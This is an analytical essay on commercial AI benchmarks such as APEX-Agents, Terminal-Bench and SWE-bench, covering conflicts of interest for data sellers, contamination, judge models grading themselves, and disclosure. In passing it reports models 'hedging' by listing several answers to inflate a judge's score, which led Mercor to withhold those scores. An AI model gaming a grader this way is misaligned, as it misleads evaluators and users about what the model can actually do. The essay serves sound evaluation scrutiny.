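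The model could still have become better at this type of test without becoming much better at professional work. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) calls generalization "shallow" when it extends only to reworded versions of the training tasks and to other tasks of the same kind. Mercor's results suggest that the gain was at least partly deeper. Most of the gain remained when the model ran in a very different harness, and the model also improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work.

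The gain may be slightly overstated. Mercor chose the larger model's training set-up by comparing at least five set-ups on a smaller model, using the same 480 tasks. A set-up chosen this way may suit those tasks a little better than it suits others.

Mercor's earlier results are harder to interpret. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) reported in *Expert data drives model performance* that training on 874 Mercor tasks had nearly doubled the pass rate of another open model, GLM 4.6, from 3.8%. A month later, Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) announced in *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* that a model trained on almost 2,000 tasks led the benchmark's legal section with 26.6%. According to a footnote, the untrained models had used a different harness from the trained one, so training may not account for all of the improvement.

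The trained model's final answers were also about three times as long as those of the model it started from. Foody and colleagues thought this increase was too moderate to suggest that the model was listing answers in the hope that one was right, and noted that the original model often replied briefly that it couldn't find the files. But the judge did not yet penalize hedging, and the length of an answer is weak evidence of whether the model was hedging.

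Readers can't tell from the leaderboard which developers bought practice tasks. Qwen's 11-point gain is larger than the 6.6-point gap between first and fifth place in November. A leading model would probably gain less from the same data, because its developer will already have trained it on similar work. Still, differences in what developers bought could explain some of the differences in rank.

### Incentives in both directions

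Low scores help Mercor sell data. When it released APEX-Agents, Mercor (2026) emphasized that leading models completed less than 25% of the tasks. Two days later it published the result for GLM 4.6 and predicted that more data would probably bring further gains.

High scores please the developers who buy the data. Mercor's *Model releases* has headlines such as "Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard". Mercor also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 before Anthropic released them, which almost certainly required Anthropic's cooperation.

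A data company's ideal benchmark is probably one where scores start low and rise after training on the company's data. Mercor's competitors advertise such gains too. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* promises "published gains on public benchmarks" and says some developers can pay only if the data improves the measures they care about. Toloka's *Data your model hasn't seen* reports an 8.9-point gain on the retail tasks of τ³-bench, a successor to τ-bench, after training on 1,540 tasks. Toloka adds that the gains were largest where its training tasks matched the work being tested.

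These incentives could affect a benchmark even if nobody falsifies a score. A builder might prefer work that is easy to turn into thousands of gradable tasks and leave out work that is harder to practice.

### Choices that affect a score

A builder makes many decisions that can raise or lower scores, often for good reasons:

| Choice | Documented example |
|---|---|
| Tasks | OpenAI selected examples for HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, that were hard for its own models. |
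| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash graded the first APEX-Agents results and also came first. |
| Metric | Mercor has named both the pass rate and the average share of criteria met as the basis of its ranking. |
| Publication | In July 2026, Mercor removed or withheld the scores of models that hedged. |
| Revision | Mercor changed the tasks, judge and instructions for APEX-Agents 1.1. |

Selecting medical examples that were hard for OpenAI's models put OpenAI at a disadvantage and, as Mercor notes in its description of the benchmark, made comparisons with other developers' models less fair. A builder's choices can therefore distort a ranking without favoring the builder.

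The choice of metric matters because agents can rank differently by pass rate than by average score, which is the average share of criteria met. Vidgen and colleagues rank agents on the leaderboard by pass rate, but Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* names average score as the primary metric. The announcement about the legal model used both, reporting that the model came first in law by pass rate and fourth overall by average score.

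Mercor had a good reason to withhold scores in July, since hedging had inflated them. But Bennett and colleagues do not name the models or give their scores, so outsiders can't tell how many models Mercor left out or whether it treated customers and other developers alike. Publishing the scores with a warning would have let outsiders check.

The revision of Terminal-Bench was easier to follow than that of APEX-Agents 1.1. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks, published an explanation for each, and compared the same agents on the old and new versions. The largest gain was 12.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. For APEX-Agents 1.1, Bennett and colleagues report that scores rose overall, but not how much each agent gained.

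The builder also chooses the harness. While preparing to train Qwen, Mercor found that its presentation tool returned an empty result on every call, even successful ones. Fixing such faults and adding a few aids, such as a reminder to finish when space was running out, raised a smaller Qwen model's average score from 22.7% to 28.7% without any training.

### A judge that is also a contestant

Vidgen and colleagues argue that a judge has less room to favor its own outputs when it grades specific criteria instead of general quality. They report that Gemini 3 Flash, judging its own outputs, wrongly marked one of 84 criteria as met, a false-positive rate of 1.2%.

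That rate is too low, because a false positive is possible only when an output misses the criterion. If Gemini missed about 60% of the 84 criteria, as its average score suggests, the rate was about 2%. With only one error in such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%.

A modest bias could have changed the winner. Suppose a fifth of Gemini's runs missed exactly one criterion. If favoritism led the judge to mark that criterion as met in an extra 5% of those runs, Gemini's pass rate would rise by one point, its whole lead over GPT-5.2. Even an extra 10% would add only two points, far less than its lead of 5.6 points over Claude Opus 4.5. The check therefore doesn't show which model deserved first place, but it is good evidence that favoritism did not put a much weaker model at the top.

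Mercor no longer uses Gemini as a judge for APEX-Agents, but it lists Gemini 3 Flash as the judge for its runs of GDPval and of a legal benchmark from Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms. Mercor's GDPval results are therefore average scores from a model, whereas OpenAI first published win rates based on professionals' judgments. A Google model leads the legal benchmark, but Claude Opus 5.5 leads on GDPval's public tasks, and Gemini 4 Carbon leads APEX-Agents 1.1, which uses a judge from DeepSeek. One would expect a different pattern if a Gemini judge decided the rankings.

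### Mercor's extended benchmarks

Mercor also adds its own tasks to other organizations' benchmarks and publishes the results as "extended" versions. Scores often drop sharply. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Opus 5.5's score falls from 83.5% to 47.5%. A reader could easily conclude that models have memorized the public tasks or need much more training data.

Mercor lists 500 public tasks and 50 new ones for SWE-bench Verified Extended, and the extended score must cover only the new ones. Claude Fable 5 passes 95.9% of the public tasks, or about 480, so it would pass 87% of the combined set even if it failed every new task. Its extended score is 78.7%. The extended score for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, must also cover only the new questions. GPT-5.6 Terra's extended score on that test is 70.7%, but it could reach only 54% on the combined set if it answered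 every new question correctly.

The drop on Terminal-Bench is thus a comparison between 89 public tasks and 99 different ones:

| Benchmark | Model | Public tasks | Mercor's tasks | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.5% | 47.5% | −36.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 85.4% | 45.8% | −39.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Grok 4.6 | 84.6% | 45.5% | −39.1 |
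| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 95.9% | 78.7% | −17.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 5 | 93.5% | 82.0% | −11.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9% | 82.7% | −0.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.8% | 78.7% | +0.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 5 | 52.0% | 61.0% | +9.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.6 Terra | 44.9% | 70.7% | +25.8 |

Scores on Terminal-Bench more likely fell because the tasks were harder than because models had memorized the public ones. Scores for models from three developers fell by nearly the same amount, although the models probably didn't all see the public tasks equally often in training. Mercor also describes the Terminal-Bench tasks it sells as "built to stay hard as models improve". Memorization could still have contributed, especially if all three developers trained heavily on similar tasks.

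The results on SWE-bench Verified fit memorization better. The two Claude models fell by 11 to 17 points while the other two barely changed, and OpenAI had already found that models could reproduce some of the public solutions. But there were only 50 new tasks, and the drops have another possible explanation. If about 40 of the new tasks were easy for all these models and the other ten were broken or extremely hard, every model would score near 80%. The models that scored highest on the public tasks would then fall the most, even if none had memorized anything.

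Mercor's new questions for Humanity's Last Exam seem easier than the public ones, so its additions don't always make models look worse. Skilled people could attempt both the public and new tasks in a benchmark to show how much of a change in scores comes from difficulty. If they did equally well on both but models did much worse on the new tasks, memorization or narrow training would be a more likely cause than difficulty.

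The extended benchmarks may also be less independent of Mercor's sales than they look. The web address of Mercor's Terminal-Bench page includes the words "ots held out", and Mercor uses "OTS" for its off-the-shelf data. This suggests that the new tasks come from the part of its catalog that Mercor withholds from sale. If so, developers that bought the rest have trained their models on tasks very similar to those in the test.

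### Four other cases

OpenAI designed GDPval, chose the outside professionals who wrote and reviewed its tasks, and tested its own models on it. Patwardhan and colleagues nevertheless found that a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, did best in the first results. Outside professionals compared the work, which limited OpenAI's control over individual verdicts, and OpenAI published some of the tasks. OpenAI had more influence over what counted as a good task and over the choice of measure, which rewards polished files produced from a clear request.

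Sierra sells customer service agents to companies, so it has practical knowledge of the work τ-bench tests. It has less stake in which developer's model wins than in what people conclude about models in general. On Sierra's banking benchmark, which requires agents to find rules among about 700 policy documents, the best score in Mercor's runs is 59.8%. A low score could help Sierra, because it sells the software and expertise around a model. But Sierra also made its tasks and graders available, which is how Zhu and colleagues discovered that an agent that did nothing could pass 38% of the original airline tasks.

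The Berkeley researchers disclose more about funding. At the end of their paper on Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues thank Snorkel AI, the Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute and UniPat AI for "financial and credit support". Snorkel's co-founder Vincent Sunn Chen also co-wrote the paper, and the company hosts leaderboards for the benchmark. Snorkel reports that the researchers share records of agents' runs with AI developers to help the developers find weaknesses.

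Berkeley's team has an academic stake too. It ranks its own harness, ALE-Claw, against commercial ones, and ALE-Claw with GPT-5.5 came second, one point behind Codex. The team knew the tasks while building ALE-Claw, which could have helped its score even if nobody tuned the harness to those tasks. But ALE-Claw is a simplified version of an existing harness, and the paper describes how the two differ.

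The dispute over FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, was about late disclosure. Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024 without revealing that OpenAI had funded it. The funding became public in December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, although Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. Some mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known that OpenAI was involved. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open and said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure.

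In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of OpenAI's o3 and found a score of about 10%. The drop from the 25% announced in December didn't prove that OpenAI had misused its access, because the model, the amount of computing power and the set of problems had all changed. But people who had relied on the 25% as a guide to the product would have expected too much of it.

### What commercial builders contribute

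Realistic benchmarks are expensive, and the companies with an interest in the results are often the ones willing to pay. APEX-Agents required 256 experts, acted-out projects lasting up to ten days, and three later audits. Even running a benchmark can strain a university's budget. In the talk that Snorkel AI published, one of the Berkeley researchers recalls that his professor was unhappy when he spent $4,000 to test one agent on 100 tasks.

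A company that sells data also has a reason to maintain its benchmark, because developers would have less reason to buy similar tasks if they found that the scores had little to do with useful ability. Mercor itself discovered the hedging in APEX-Agents, changed the judge and revised the tasks. Bennett and colleagues argue that builders should maintain benchmarks as they would software. Researchers may have little incentive to do that work once their paper is published.

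Mercor's stake in the results puts it in an awkward position, but it has made them easier to check by publishing the benchmark's tasks, rubrics, reference answers and harness. For the trained Qwen models, it also released the weights, the training code and the records of the test runs. Outsiders can test these models but can't freely repeat the training, because the training tasks are still for sale.

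One of the Berkeley researchers gives a more general defense of training for a benchmark. He argues that developers will collect data to improve on any widely used test, so the remedy is to build tests that reward useful improvements. This is persuasive if the tasks represent the work well, but if they don't, practice can raise the score much faster than it improves performance on the actual work.

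### Disclosure, private tasks and independent runs

Disclosure helps readers decide which choices to examine, but it can't correct a score. Vidgen and colleagues make their affiliation with Mercor clear in their paper, but they don't mention that Mercor sells training data to developers on the leaderboard. A general statement about these sales would help, and naming the tested models that had trained on Mercor's APEX-Agents tasks would help more, though Mercor's contracts may not allow it to name them.

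Keeping tasks private makes it harder to train models on the test. For APEX-1, an older benchmark of written professional tasks, Mercor kept 400 cases private and published 100 others, according to *The AI Productivity Index* (2025). Mercor's statements about APEX-Agents conflict. It describes the entire dataset as open, then says on the same page that the full set "stays private" to keep models from training on it. Anyone who accepts the terms can download all 240 current tasks.

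Keeping tasks private would not stop developers from training models for the test, because a seller of training data can offer them thousands of similar tasks without revealing any test questions. Outsiders also can't check private tasks, so an organization that neither sells training data nor develops models would be a better choice to hold them, if it had the money and experts to maintain them.

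Independent runs can catch errors in a score, but only if the set-up is the same. Mercor publishes the settings for its leaderboard run of Claude Opus 5.5, including maximum reasoning effort. Someone who left these settings blank would run Claude without extended thinking and probably get a lower score. This is one reason not to treat the top score of 59.1% in Artificial Analysis's version of APEX-Agents as refuting Mercor's 84.2%, though it doesn't confirm Mercor's score either.

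The match is closer for Terminal-Bench 2.1, on which Mercor tested the two untrained Qwen models before reporting how much its training had helped. Its results were within the margin of error of Artificial Analysis's 44.9% and 51.3%, so Mercor did not exaggerate the gain by starting from an unusually low score.

Two runs of a benchmark can produce the same misleading score if they use the same faulty tasks. OpenAI examined SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks before concluding that about 30% of them were broken, and rerunning the benchmark would only have repeated the faults. OpenAI also had a stake in that benchmark, because its models appeared on it, but others could check its reasons against the public tasks.

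Readers can also check a result against tasks from a different builder. MBABench 2.0, one of the benchmarks that Snorkel AI lists, has 101 tasks in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets. Its best score is 15.8%, for GPT-6 Astra in Codex. The scores above 80% on APEX-Agents are compatible with this result because building a whole model is different from answering a question about one, and the leading agents differ too. But a bank would get a very different idea of how much financial work an agent can do depending on which benchmark it looked at.
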